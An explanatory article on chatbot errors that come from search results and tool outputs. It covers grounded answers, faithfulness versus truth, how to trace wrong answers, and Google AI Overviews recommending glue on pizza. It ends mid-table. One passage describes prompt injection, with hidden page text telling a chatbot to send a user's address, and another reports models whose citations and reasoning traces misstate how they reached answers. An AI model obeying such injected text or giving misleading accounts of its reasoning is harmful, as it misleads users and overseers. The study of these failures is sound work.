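# Chatbot errors that come from search results and tool outputs

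## How search-backed answers are made and where errors enter

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. It can answer from training memory, which is what the model absorbed during training and can reproduce without looking anything up. It can also draw on material it fetches while the user waits, such as web pages, company documents or the result of a calculation. An answer composed from fetched material is called a grounded answer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer tools that produce grounded answers.

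A grounded answer can be wrong because the model accurately repeats bad material. Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, recommended putting glue on pizza because of a Reddit joke, and xAI's Grok 4 took a surname from a meme about itself. An answer is faithful if the source it relies on supports it, whether or not the source is true. A source-caused failure is a faithful answer that is false or unsuitable.

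### One question from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Linden Café, an invented café, closes on Sundays. It now closes at four, but it closed at six until last year, and an online tourist guide still lists the old time.

The model first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, Claude searches the web for information such as recent events, current prices and facts about particular organisations that might have changed. The model searches for opening hours, for example, because they can change. It answers greetings and questions about mathematics or settled facts without searching. Developers can make Claude search more or less readily through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model before any user writes.

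It then writes a query, perhaps "Linden Café Sunday opening hours". One question can lead to several searches. Google's *AI features and your website* calls this "query fan-out" and says that AI Overviews and AI Mode, the company's conversational form of search, may run related searches across subtopics and data sources before writing a response.

Retrieved content is the text that a search or document lookup gives the model. A typical search result has a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short extract from the page. Anthropic's tool also gives the date the site was last updated. Some models can also open the pages in the results. OpenAI lists three actions for its search tool: searching, opening a page, and finding text within a page. Developers can restrict the tool to stored copies instead of the live web.

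The search for the café returns three results. The snippet from the café's own site mentions cinnamon buns but not opening hours. The tourist guide's snippet reads "Sun 9–18", and the third result is a review of the cakes. The full page on the café's site lists the correct closing time, but the guide's snippet appears to answer the question, so the model doesn't open any of the pages. It writes that the café closes at six on Sundays and links to the guide. The user arrives at five and finds the café closed.

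The link shows only part of this process. OpenAI notes that its models often consult more sources than they cite, and Anthropic's citations include at most 150 characters of the cited page. Users can't tell from the finished answer whether the model passed over a better page.

A call to a calculator works the same way. If the user asks what four coffees cost with a ten percent tip, the model decides to calculate, writes out the calculation, receives the result and puts it in a sentence. Tool output is anything that a program, a service or a second model returns. One of Anthropic's examples for developers follows a search with a calculation. The user wants to know the current share prices of Apple and Google, and then which company has the better price-to-earnings ratio. If the search returned a wrong price, the ratio in the answer would be wrong even if the arithmetic were correct.

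A chatbot can also use a second model as a tool. The main model has it look up the café's hours and gets back a short report, which may not mention that the hours came from an old guide. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, classes search results, tool results and reports from subordinate models together as "conversational inputs". Anthropic wants Claude to use judgment with all of them. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites.

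### Faithful and true

Whether a source supports an answer is one question, and whether the answer is true is another. The café can illustrate all four combinations.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported by the source** | "Closes at four", with a link to the café's own page, which lists four | **Source-caused failure:** "Closes at six", with a link to the old guide, which lists six |
| **Not supported by the source** | "Closes at four", with a link to the old guide, which lists six | "Closes at eight", although no page gives that time |

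The answer "closes at eight" is a hallucination, a claim that neither the sources nor the facts support. A reading error, in which the model misstates or misinterprets its source, can look much the same to the user. For instance, the model might give the hours of the bakery next door as the café's. The true answer with the wrong link is the easiest of the four to overlook because the user still gets the correct hours.

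Some bad answers contain no false statement. For example, a restaurant reviewer might joke that the only way to get a Sunday table is to turn up in a wedding dress, and a chatbot might pass this on as a tip. The chatbot has reported the review accurately, and the joke was never a factual claim, but the answer is still unsuitable. It counts as a source-caused failure because it is faithful to the review.

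For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, split the resulting summaries into 98,020 single claims and compared each claim with the pages cited for it. The pages failed to support 11.0 percent of the claims. They contradicted 4.1 percent and did not address another 7.0 percent, at least in the text that the researchers could retrieve. A site's credibility had little bearing on whether the claim matched the page, so choosing good sources and summarizing them accurately are separate problems. The comparison did not test whether the supported claims were true, and a claim copied correctly from an outdated page would have counted as supported. The researchers also excluded pages on Reddit and other social platforms, where people post many jokes.

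### Five points where an error can enter

An error can enter at any of five steps the system takes: deciding whether to search, writing the query, choosing sources, reading them, or warning the user. The outdated guide caused no error until a chatbot relied on it. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, followed a similar rule when they labelled 1,243 failed searches by AI systems. When bad evidence first appeared in a tool's result, they never placed the error at the tool's message. They placed it at the call if the call was faulty, and otherwise at the first step that misread or misused the result.

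A model that doesn't search has to answer from its training data, which may contain only last year's opening hours. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) gave four OpenAI and Anthropic models 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained. The models searched on 87.5 to 93.9 percent of the questions and got none right when they didn't search. Searching can also introduce errors, though this risk is smaller. In a separate set of questions about older facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to search on 243 that it had answered correctly with search turned off, and it got 33 of them wrong.

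A query can fail by leaving something out. If it omits the town's name, the search engine may return a different Linden Café, and the model will then report accurate hours for the wrong place. Kale's annotators sorted a sample of failed searches by hand. For the older facts, the share of failures they attributed to the query ranged from 49.8 percent for GPT-5 to 59.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

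On questions about recent changes, the choice of sources mattered about as much as the queries. For GPT-5-mini, the annotators attributed 44.6 percent of failures to queries, 44.6 percent to sources and 10.8 percent to evidence that the model found but left out of its answer. Kale's category of poor sources includes both outdated pages and pages with too little information to answer the question, so only some of these cases are source-caused failures.

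The search system contributes substantially to these errors. When Kale switched off the built-in search and supplied a summary of the top two Google results, accuracy on the recent changes rose from 61–71 percent to 85–91 percent. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the whole gain can't be attributed to better sources. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which covers 761,495 citations, models that share a search backend cite similar types of source, which also suggests that the backend matters.

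The sources may also differ from the ones a person would see. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8 percent of the sites cited in AI Overviews were absent from the first page of ordinary results for the same search. The only technical requirements for a supporting link are that the page is in Google's index and is eligible to appear with a snippet, although ranking still determines which pages appear.

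Sometimes there is no good page to choose because the web has little or no good material on the question. Such a question is called a data void. If the Linden Café had no website, for example, the old guide might be the only result. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives uncommon and nonsensical searches as examples of data voids, acknowledges that lower-quality information can appear in their results, and describes changes meant to keep AI Overviews from appearing for them.

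The most common shortcut at the reading stage is to read very little. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), Walters, Chen and Toni recorded a real case like the café example. They told GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its OpenAI family, that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna cited an outdated article on PayPal's own site, so a rule that favours official sources would not have helped.

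Luna answered from snippets alone in 53.6 percent of its live searches. The researchers then used frozen retrieval, in which every test run receives the same stored search results and only the model's use of them varies. Across seven model configurations, answers were out of date 6.4 percent of the time when the model opened no page and 1.3 percent when it opened a page and cited it. A further test makes reading the page the likelier cause of that gap, though harder questions might explain part of it. On 50 claims about sport, the model gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the right page among the results, and never when the researchers placed the page in its prompt.

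Even after choosing a poor source and reading it hastily, the model can still warn the user. It could mention that six o'clock comes from a tourist guide of uncertain date. It could also abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the evidence is not good enough. Prompting affects how often this happens. Walters and colleagues ended most of their questions with a required verdict line that allowed "cannot verify" as an entry, and in a separate check that line lowered Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 percentage points. Ordinary users don't add such a line, so the researchers think their count of Luna's failures is probably too low.

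### Errors with other causes

A model might also give six o'clock without relying on the guide, because the old hours were in its training data. Replacing the guide with a better page might not remove a falsehood learned in training. Walters and colleagues saw this with the small model qwen3-8b, which endorsed the outdated claim in 8 of 49 cases even with the correct page in its prompt.

A link does not show whether an error came from the page or from the model. When the researchers asked the model for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to up-to-date answers. Most of the outdated answers were therefore not the fault of the pages they cited.

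Prompt injection is a separate problem. OpenAI describes it as placing instructions in web content to try to override what the model should do. The café's page would be an example if it carried hidden text telling the chatbot to send the user's address to a stranger. The old guide only makes a claim about opening hours, which the model accepts. Anthropic's rule for Claude is to treat instructions inside conversational inputs as information, not as orders. A model could follow that rule perfectly and still send the user to a closed café, because the rule does not cover outdated opening hours.

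### Why companies ground answers, and what the training rewards

Google gives developers three reasons to ground answers in search: fewer hallucinations, access to current information, and citations that let users see where a claim comes from. On Kale's questions about older facts, search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5 to 90.7 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 41.4 to 74.7 percent. Haiku gained 295 correct answers by searching and lost 33. Newer, better models are now on sale, but they have the same reason to search for anything that happened after their training.

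Companies also train models to stay close to what they retrieve. Google uses reinforcement learning for AI Mode, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Google describes a reward for statements that are likely to be accurate and "also backed up by inputs". Statements usually meet both conditions or neither, but the old guide's "closes at six" is fully backed up by the input and false. The scoring system could reliably withhold the reward only if it had the café's real hours. Checking whether an answer matches a page is much easier than checking whether the page is true, so training probably enforces backing by the input more reliably than accuracy.

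Researchers describe the same tension. According to *FaithfulRAG* (2025), earlier methods for making models respect retrieved text reduced stubborn reliance on training memory but led to "blind acceptance of flawed contexts". *When Context Misleads* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between factuality and faithfulness, and proposes that the system decide for each request how far to rely on the user's prompt, the retrieved text or the model's own memory. Both papers propose new methods, so the researchers have some incentive to make older ones look bad, but the café case also shows the trade-off. A model with last year's hours in its training memory retrieves two pages that disagree, and the outdated guide matches its memory. Training it to be more suspicious of retrieved text could lead it to doubt the café's own page, which would be a false rejection (refusing or doubting a sound source).

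## How to trace a wrong answer to its source

Correcting a wrong answer requires knowing where it came from, because replacing a page won't help if the model misread a page that was correct. The procedure is to record the answer, confirm that it was real, repeat the question, check each claim against its cited page, and rerun the question under changed conditions. Most of this takes only a browser. Changing the conditions usually requires a developer's access to the model, but it is the only step that tests what caused the error.

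### Record the answer and confirm that it was real

A useful record of a wrong answer includes the exact question, the date and time, the product and model, the device, the full answer, every link, and any searches the product shows. It also includes a saved copy of each cited page, because the page's owner may correct or delete it. The wording and the device are worth recording because both can affect the sources used. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that cosmetic changes to the wording of a query led to different sources and different text, and that AI Overviews drew on an average of 10.4 sources for mobile searches and 9.4 for desktop ones.

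The model's name alone does not identify the product, and the same model can cite different sources in different products. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) put 401 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant, three times each on the ChatGPT website and three times each through OpenAI's API, the interface that developers use. With search on, only about 4 percent of the web addresses cited for a question appeared in both settings. A developer who reruns a user's question through the API may therefore be testing a different set of sources.

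The next step is to confirm that the chatbot gave the answer. Anyone can edit a screenshot, and Google said in 2024 that people had widely shared fake screenshots of AI Overviews. A link to the conversation or an entry in the company's log is better evidence. Failing to reproduce the answer does not prove that someone faked it, because AI Overviews can change from day to day. Xu and colleagues therefore counted a search that came up again on a later date as a new observation.

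### Repeat the question

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, describes an answer as "one draw from a distribution". Identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources, even when the answers read much the same. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared the sources cited in two runs of the same query. Of all the sources cited in either run, about 30 percent appeared in both for Gemini, 40 percent for SearchGPT and 50 percent for Perplexity.

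Answers to the same question also vary. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) put 200 list questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for two countries. Two answers to the same question named a different first item 32 percent of the time. The visible searches and sources explained little of this variation, and ChatGPT answers differed even when the query and cited sites were the same. Anyone repeating a question to trace an error should use the product that made it, because products can differ consistently. Asked for three folk sports from Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first in every run, while Perplexity never listed it. Repetition shows how often an answer occurs but not whether it is right, because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time.

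Doing all the repeats on one day helps keep changes to the web from affecting the result. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) compared only runs at most 24 hours apart and still had to discard some. Only 42.2 percent of its ChatGPT runs cited anything, because ChatGPT often skipped the search for questions that asked for a definition. It also helps to count runs with a search separately from runs without one.

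The number of repeats needed depends on what is at stake. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) treats seven or eight as only a starting point, because that number comes from a small set of Swiss queries, and recommends continuing until the estimate is precise enough for the decision. Repeats are still needed when the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, is set to zero, because the search index and the retrieval can still change. Rare errors need more runs. If an error occurs one time in ten, there is a 12 percent chance that it won't appear in 20 runs.

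A developer with logs can also compare a wrong run with a right one and look for the first difference. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026), a study of a company's document assistant, lists five places to look: the choice of tool or collection, the searches, the reasoning, the number of steps, and the writing of the final answer. In one of its examples, the same question led to four searches in one run and three different ones in another. If the right runs about the Linden Café all opened the café's own page and the wrong runs did not, missing that page is a plausible cause of the error, but the comparison alone doesn't prove it.

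### Check each claim against its page

To trace a wrong answer, a reviewer first splits it into single claims. "The Linden Café on Mill Street closes at six on Sundays" contains an address and a closing time, and the cited page may support only one of them. For each claim, the reviewer finds the relevant passage and notes whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it. The reviewer then checks the claim against a better source. If a claim is false but supported, the source may have caused the error. A claim without support may come from a misreading, from training memory or from a page that the model read but did not cite.

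A working link can mislead in several ways. *Verified Misguidance*, published in May 2026, tested ten models from five companies on 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, which are specialist question-and-answer sites. Researchers judged that 5.1 percent of citations led to a page that didn't suit the purpose of the question, 27.1 percent relied on a type of source that wasn't credible enough for the subject, and 30.6 percent accompanied an answer that didn't reflect the page. Only 0.42 percent failed on all three counts, which is what chance would produce if the three problems were unrelated. A page that supports the answer may therefore still be a poor source, so the tester has to check for that separately.

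A chatbot can cite an unsuitable source accurately. When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated a fitness app's blog almost word for word. The researchers gave the citation full marks for accuracy but the lowest mark for suitability, because the blog was a weak source for a medical question. If the blog had been wrong, the answer would have been wrong too.

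In another case, GPT-5 cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the statement that about 99.4 percent of people infected with Covid-19 did not die. The page does not contain that figure, and the study labels the claim "fabricated". That label seems too harsh, because the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which imply a survival rate of 99.4 percent. A language model assigned the study's labels, and the researchers checked this one by searching for matching phrases, which cannot detect a calculation. Someone checking a single answer should see whether a number can be calculated from the source before calling it unsupported.

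Lost qualifiers are also easy to miss. The study's scale has five levels: "supported", "amplified" (the answer drops an important qualifier), "contradicted" (the answer reverses a claim or states a hedged one as certain), "misattributed" and "fabricated". The 30.6 percent failure rate covers only the last two, so it would not include an answer that changed "usually closes at six" to "closes at six".

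Some links that chatbots cite no longer work. GPT-5 cited a US national climate assessment at a government address that had gone offline in June 2025. Between 2.1 and 15.5 percent of citations led to unreachable pages, depending on the model. Even when chatbots agree on an answer, their citations may not support it. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, but 80 to 100 percent of the citations from Google's and Perplexity's models did not support their claims, while every citation from Anthropic's models did.

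The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot identify which stage of a system caused a failure. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that comparing an answer with its links can test whether a source could support a claim, but not whether the source led the chatbot to make it.

### Rerun under changed conditions

To check whether a suspect page caused the error, a tester can run the same question in four ways, keeping everything else the same: as deployed, with search off, with the page removed from the results, and with the page corrected. Outsiders can rarely remove a page from a live search, so they usually have to save the search results and supply them to the model through a substitute search tool. The first run with this tool should use the saved results unchanged. If the error does not return at roughly its old rate, the substitute setup is missing whatever caused it, and the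 tester can learn little about the live product from the other runs.

| Likely cause | What the retrieved pages say | Search off | Suspect page removed | Suspect page corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source fault | The suspect page makes the false claim | Error becomes rare | Error becomes rare | Error becomes rare |
| Reading error | The suspect page is right, but the answer misstates it | Error becomes rare | Error becomes rare | Nothing to correct, though clearer wording may help |
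| Training memory | The pages may be right or wrong | Error stays common | Error stays common | Error may stay or disappear |
| Missing evidence | No page answers the question | Model guesses or abstains | Little changes | Adding a page with the answer removes the error |

Reviewers can tell a reading error from missing evidence by checking everything the model retrieved, not just the page it cited. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a method for repairing failed answers, makes the same distinction. It keeps the retrieved documents and has a model redo the reasoning if they were sufficient, but rewrites the queries and searches again if sensible queries returned nothing relevant. Teams that need finer categories can start from the classification and labelled set of wrong answers that Leung, Belbahri and colleagues released with *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented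 Generation Systems* (2025).

A wrong answer can fit two rows. If the old tourist guide is the only page that mentions Sunday hours, the error comes from the guide and goes uncorrected because there is no better page.

The last column is the easiest to misread. Correcting a page removes a false claim and adds the true one, and the true one may fix an error that never came from the page. In the test by Walters and colleagues on 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs, gemma-4-31b endorsed 25 with no evidence in its prompt and none with the right page. Those 25 errors could not have come from a page, yet a good page fixed them. Improvement after a correction is therefore weak evidence about the cause unless the other two tests agree.

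### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester asks 20 times under each condition when the Linden Café closes on Sundays. It closes at four, but the old guide lists six. The numbers here are invented.

| Condition | Runs that answer "six" |
|---|---|
| As deployed | 14 of 20 |
| Search off | 1 of 20 |
| Guide removed | 2 of 20 |
| Guide corrected to four | 1 of 20 |

The guide is very probably the cause. The model rarely answers "six" without search, so training memory cannot explain most of the errors, and removing the guide gets rid of nearly all of them. If the guide made no difference, a gap as large as 14 wrong answers with it and 2 without it would arise by chance in about one comparison in 4,000. The difference between 2 wrong answers without the guide and 1 without search is too small to interpret with so few runs. The tester should still read the 2 wrong answers that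 remained without the guide, in case another site has copied its hours.

The tester should also look at the runs that did not say "six". With search off, most of them will probably be abstentions, because few models know the hours of a small café. An abstention does not show that the model knows the right answer. In the test of athletes' clubs, qwen3-8b endorsed 1 of 50 outdated claims without evidence, but 16 of 49 when it could search. Part of the rise may have come from the model being more willing to give a verdict at all. Across all the claims in the study, it gave 221 definite verdicts without search and 355 with it. Recording right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately makes this kind of change visible.

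Now suppose that the model answers "six" in 13 of 20 runs with search off. It gives the old time without seeing the guide, so training memory is enough to explain the error, and removing the guide will probably change little. With search on, however, the model may still be copying from the guide, since the guide and the training memory give the same time. The tester can check by changing the time in the guide to a third one, such as seven. If the answers change to seven, the model is following the guide. Over many questions, the share of planted falsehoods that reach the answer is the adoption rate, or the override rate if the count covers only questions that the model answers correctly unaided.

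### Holding the search results fixed

*Retrieved but Not Read*, the October 2026 study by Walters and colleagues, is a good example of how to isolate a single stage. The researchers used frozen retrieval to find out why models give outdated answers when the right page is available. They tested seven configurations, which were GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3-Flash, gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and qwen3-8b, plus gemma-4-31b with and without reasoning. The questions were about facts that had changed after the models' training, such as player transfers, company results and drug labels.

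For each of 223 facts, every search returned the same ten stored results, whatever the model typed. The researchers made sure the page with the right answer was among them, adding it if the search engine had not ranked it in the top ten. This ruled out bad queries and missing pages as causes of a wrong answer, leaving the model's choice and use of the results. Because the results were fixed, the test cannot measure how often a live search would have missed the right page.

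Excluding abstentions, search made every configuration more accurate at checking claims. The gains ranged from 27 percentage points for qwen3-8b (58.4 to 85.4 percent) to 42 for gpt-oss-120b (51.0 to 93.1 percent). The remaining errors were concentrated in answers for which the models had read the least. Of the answers based only on search snippets, 6.4 percent were outdated, compared with 1.3 percent of those that cited an opened page.

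Sport accounts for much of that gap. Among the open-weight models, which anyone can download, 20.2 percent of snippet-only answers about sport were outdated, compared with 2.1 percent of those that cited an opened page. In the stored results, snippets about sport contained the current club for 72 percent of the facts and the old club for 70 percent. A model that read only snippets therefore often saw both, which may explain the outdated answers. Snippets about drug labels never contained the outdated version, and they contained the new one only 8 percent of the time.

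Each model determined when to open a page, so the researchers also ran tests that changed one thing at a time. In one test, they repeated the full question after each page the model opened. This corrected 41 of 157 answers in which the model had failed to identify the outdated line in a list of facts. They reran only failures, so ordinary variation between runs may account for some of the corrections.

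They also checked whether the frozen test resembled the live product. When Luna had given an outdated answer to a question using live search, it gave one again in 13 percent of the frozen runs. The rate was 5 percent for questions it had answered correctly. The stored results evidently reproduced part of the live problem, but most individual failures did not recur.

### What can still mislead the tester

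Removing the guide may not change the answer, because another page may repeat its hours. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this effect in long documents. They gave four models six pages at a time and covered the passage containing the answer, then every other passage stating the same fact. Where copies existed, 41 to 56 percent of correct answers stayed correct when only the main passage was covered, but not when all the copies were covered too. The test used only 25 to 32 answers per model, all of them true, but a false claim repeated on several pages should behave the same way.

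The remedy is to find the copies and remove them together. Searching the results for a distinctive string such as "9–18" is a good start, but someone has to read the matches. In the same study, a plain text search found 88 percent of the pages with copies, but only a quarter of the pages it flagged contained one. Removing every copy can show that the answer depends on the claim, but not which page the model read. Pages can also cause an error together. If one page says that the café keeps holiday hours on Sundays and another lists the holiday hours, removing either page could stop the error. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for dividing credit among sources, takes such combinations into account.

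A citation may not show where an answer came from, because a model may write the answer first and then attach whichever page looks like a plausible source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, and they found it in up to 57 percent of citations in their experiment. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

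Planted words moved 9 to 15 percent of this model's citations on questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 percent on questions based on other web text. Khan and Bhuyan note a more innocent explanation, which is that citing a passage that now contains the words could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. Either way, a citation is weak evidence of where the answer came from, so a tester should include uncited search results among the pages to remove.

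The same study shows why the unchanged run matters. In one version, the researchers altered passages that the model already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited these passages in every unaltered run and in 79 to 90 percent of cases after the change, so the planted words had, if anything, made the citations less common. Without the unaltered runs for comparison, 79 to 90 percent would have looked like a huge effect.

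A displayed reasoning trace, the text in which a model appears to work through the question before answering, is also unreliable evidence of what caused an error. *How Do LLMs Cite?* cites earlier work in which models' stated reasons did not necessarily match how they reached their answers. Khan and Bhuyan describe similar findings for Search-R1 and ReSearch, two models trained to search, whose traces did not always match their searches, the information they retrieved or their answers. The software's log is better evidence of which searches ran and which pages the model opened, though it cannot show which page shaped the answer.

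To trace wrong answers to their source, researchers have begun to look inside the models. Walters and colleagues gave three open-weight models a fact sheet that named a player's old club, together with the player's current Wikipedia page, which named the new one. They then estimated which club each model favoured at successive layers, the stages through which it processes text. When qwen3-8b got the answer wrong, the new club was typically ahead until the old one overtook it in the final layers, so the page had influenced the model without changing its answer. The researchers did not test whether altering the layers would change the answer, so they have described how these failures unfold but not established their cause.

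## Jokes and satire relayed as advice in Google's AI Overviews

Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024. Within weeks, people were sharing screenshots of summaries that recommended adding glue to pizza and eating rocks. Many of the screenshots in circulation were fake, but these two answers were real, and both presented jokes as advice.

### Where the glue and the rocks came from

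When a user asked how to stop cheese from sliding off a pizza, the overview suggested adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to the sauce. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the suggestion to a Reddit comment posted 11 years earlier. The main evidence is the matching wording. Google later gave glue on pizza as an example of bad advice from forums, which supports the trace. Outsiders never tested the cause directly because they couldn't remove the comment and repeat the search.

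Hardly anyone seriously asks "How many rocks should I eat?", but Google's AI overview for that question linked to a satirical article about eating rocks. The Onion had published the article, and a company that sells geological software had republished it on its own site, where the link led. Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, quotes an overview shown to a reporter, which read "Eating the right rocks can be good for you" and gave the minerals they contain as the reason.

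A better system would have answered the question about how many rocks to eat without searching. The question assumes that people should eat rocks, and a language model can reject that from what it learned in training. Searching made a wrong answer more likely because the pages that addressed the question were jokes. Choosing better sources would have been harder. A filter could block The Onion's own site, but the copy of its article was on the site of a firm that works with geologists, which might look like a good source on rocks.

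In the glue case, searching was reasonable because cooks have this problem and write about it. A better system would have avoided the error when choosing sources, by preferring a recipe site to an old comment by an anonymous user. If it had retrieved the comment anyway, it could still have recognized the joke, since glue isn't food. A warning to the user would have been a weak last defence. "A Reddit user suggests glue" is still bad advice, although the attribution would have alerted most readers.

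### Google's explanation and fixes

Google published its explanation on 30 May 2024, writing that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate", because the system is designed to show only information that top web results support. Google said that when an overview is wrong, it is usually because the system misinterpreted the query, missed a nuance of language on a page, or had little good information available.

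Google gave the question about eating rocks as an example of a data void. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had searched for it, and few pages treated it seriously. Absurd questions often have this problem. Doctors don't publish advice on how many rocks to eat because nobody needs it, so the few pages that match the words are likely to be jokes. A search engine ranks pages against one another, so one comes first even when all of them are poor. An ordinary results page would have shown the article under its own headline, but the overview presented its content as an answer without that context.

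Google attributed the advice about putting glue on pizza to "sarcastic or troll-y content" from discussion forums, which it otherwise values as a source of first-hand information. That doesn't explain why the system used this content instead of a recipe. A data void doesn't explain it either, because sound advice about pizza is easy to find.

Google also said that some of the most alarming screenshots were fabricated, and that overviews about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression "never appeared". It encouraged people who saw such screenshots to run the search themselves. That was a poor test at the time because Google was also removing overviews for some searches, so a missing overview didn't prove that a screenshot was fake.

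The company reported more than a dozen technical changes and described several of them:

- It improved the detection of nonsensical queries, which should not produce an overview, and limited the use of satire and humour.
- It limited the use of user-generated content, such as forum posts, in answers that could give misleading advice.
- It restricted overviews for kinds of query where they had not proved helpful.
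- It added restrictions for health questions. It already aimed not to show overviews for hard news.

These changes mostly determine whether an overview appears and which pages it uses. They keep jokes out of the model's input but don't make it better at recognising them.

Google said it found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. The policies cover content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited, so the figure would not include a harmless falsehood, such as the wrong closing time for a café. Google did not say whether it counted the answers about glue and rocks as violations.

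The number also depends on what Google noticed. The company says it monitors feedback and outside reports, but users can't report an error they don't recognise. Counting unique queries also gives a question asked by a million people the same weight as one asked by a single person. On accuracy, Google said only that AI Overviews performed about as well as featured snippets, the older feature that shows an extract from a web page above the results, and it gave no figure for either. Measuring an error rate requires checking a sample of answers, as later audits did.

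### Whether the joke answers were hallucinations

Google was right that the glue advice was not a hallucination, because it had a source. But the source was a joke, and the overview repeated it as serious advice. Most people who read the comment would have understood that the commenter wasn't recommending glue.

The error can therefore be blamed on both the source and the overview's reading of it. The comment literally recommends glue, and the overview repeated it accurately. But the writer didn't mean it as advice, and the comment was harmless in its original setting, so the overview also misread it. A company that blames the source will show fewer forum posts and lose good advice along with the jokes. If it treats the error as a misreading, it will try to improve the model's ability to recognize tone, which could also help with jokes on reputable sites.

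A tester could check whether the model had missed the joke by leaving the glue comment in the search results and adding a sentence that says it is a joke. If the answer no longer mentioned glue, the model had probably failed to recognise the humour. If the glue remained, the model was also failing to use plain statements about the text it was given.

Google's broader claim that AI Overviews generally don't make things up is harder to defend. Google acknowledged a small number of cases in which overviews misinterpreted a page and gave inaccurate information. In 2026, Xu and colleagues also found claims in overviews that the cited pages did not support, although some may be true or supported by pages the overviews did not cite. The German cases described below include statements that were both false and absent from the sources.

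### News reports became the next source

Within two weeks of Google's explanation, AI Overviews was recommending glue on pizza again. 9to5Google reported that Colin McMillen, a developer, searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got an overview that recommended glue and cited news articles about Google's original mistake. One of those articles came from Business Insider, according to Roytburg. Journalists at The Verge got the same result, and a featured snippet also repeated the information.

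This was a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes its later input. Journalists quoted an overview's strange advice about glue and pizza, including the amount of glue. Their articles then became some of the closest matches for a search on the subject, and the system extracted the quoted advice from them without the explanation that it was wrong. The coverage also prompted the search, since few people would ask how much glue to use unless they had heard about the first answer.

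The articles presented the glue advice as a mistake, and the overview repeated it anyway. This was close to a test of whether labeling the joke would have prevented the error. The second glue answer was a clearer reading error than the first, because a user who opened the article would have seen at once that it did not recommend glue.

Neither deleting the Reddit comment nor limiting satire and forum posts would have prevented the second answer, because the new sources were ordinary journalism. Better detection of nonsensical queries should have helped, but the overview appeared despite Google's announced improvements. The featured snippet suggests that the problem isn't confined to generated text, since a system can also mislead people by extracting a sentence from an article.

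Google appears to have stopped the loop by no longer showing the overview. 9to5Google could not get an overview for the query or similar ones, and Fortune's reporters got none when they tried searches about pizza, cheese and glue. BrightEdge, a marketing firm, estimated that the share of searches with an overview had fallen from 84 to 15 percent. Google disputed these figures and said BrightEdge's queries were not representative of its traffic.

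Roytburg compares the episode to "Google bombing", a prank from the 2000s. People linked the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography from so many sites that the biography became the top result for the phrase. The articles about glue had a similar effect, although the journalists who wrote them were trying to correct an error, not manipulate the ranking.

### An early experiment with sarcastic passages

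In the year of the glue answer, researchers began testing how models handle sarcasm in retrieved text. For *Emotional RAG LLMs* (first titled *Reading with Intent*), Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) took questions from Natural Questions, a standard set that comes with Wikipedia passages, and had five language models rewrite the passages sarcastically. In one version, the models kept the facts correct. In another, they first changed the facts, including the right answer if the passage contained it, and then added the sarcasm.

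Four models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families then answered each question using ten passages. The researchers tested the original passages, a set in which every passage was sarcastic but true, and two mixed sets containing false sarcastic passages. In one mixed set, they placed the false passages next to correct ones. In the other, they added the false passages to the searchable collection, and the search system selected which passages to use. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with an ordinary prompt.

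| Passages | Llama2-7B-chat | Llama2-70B-chat | Mistral-8b | Mistral-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.6 | 50.9 | 46.3 | 46.4 |
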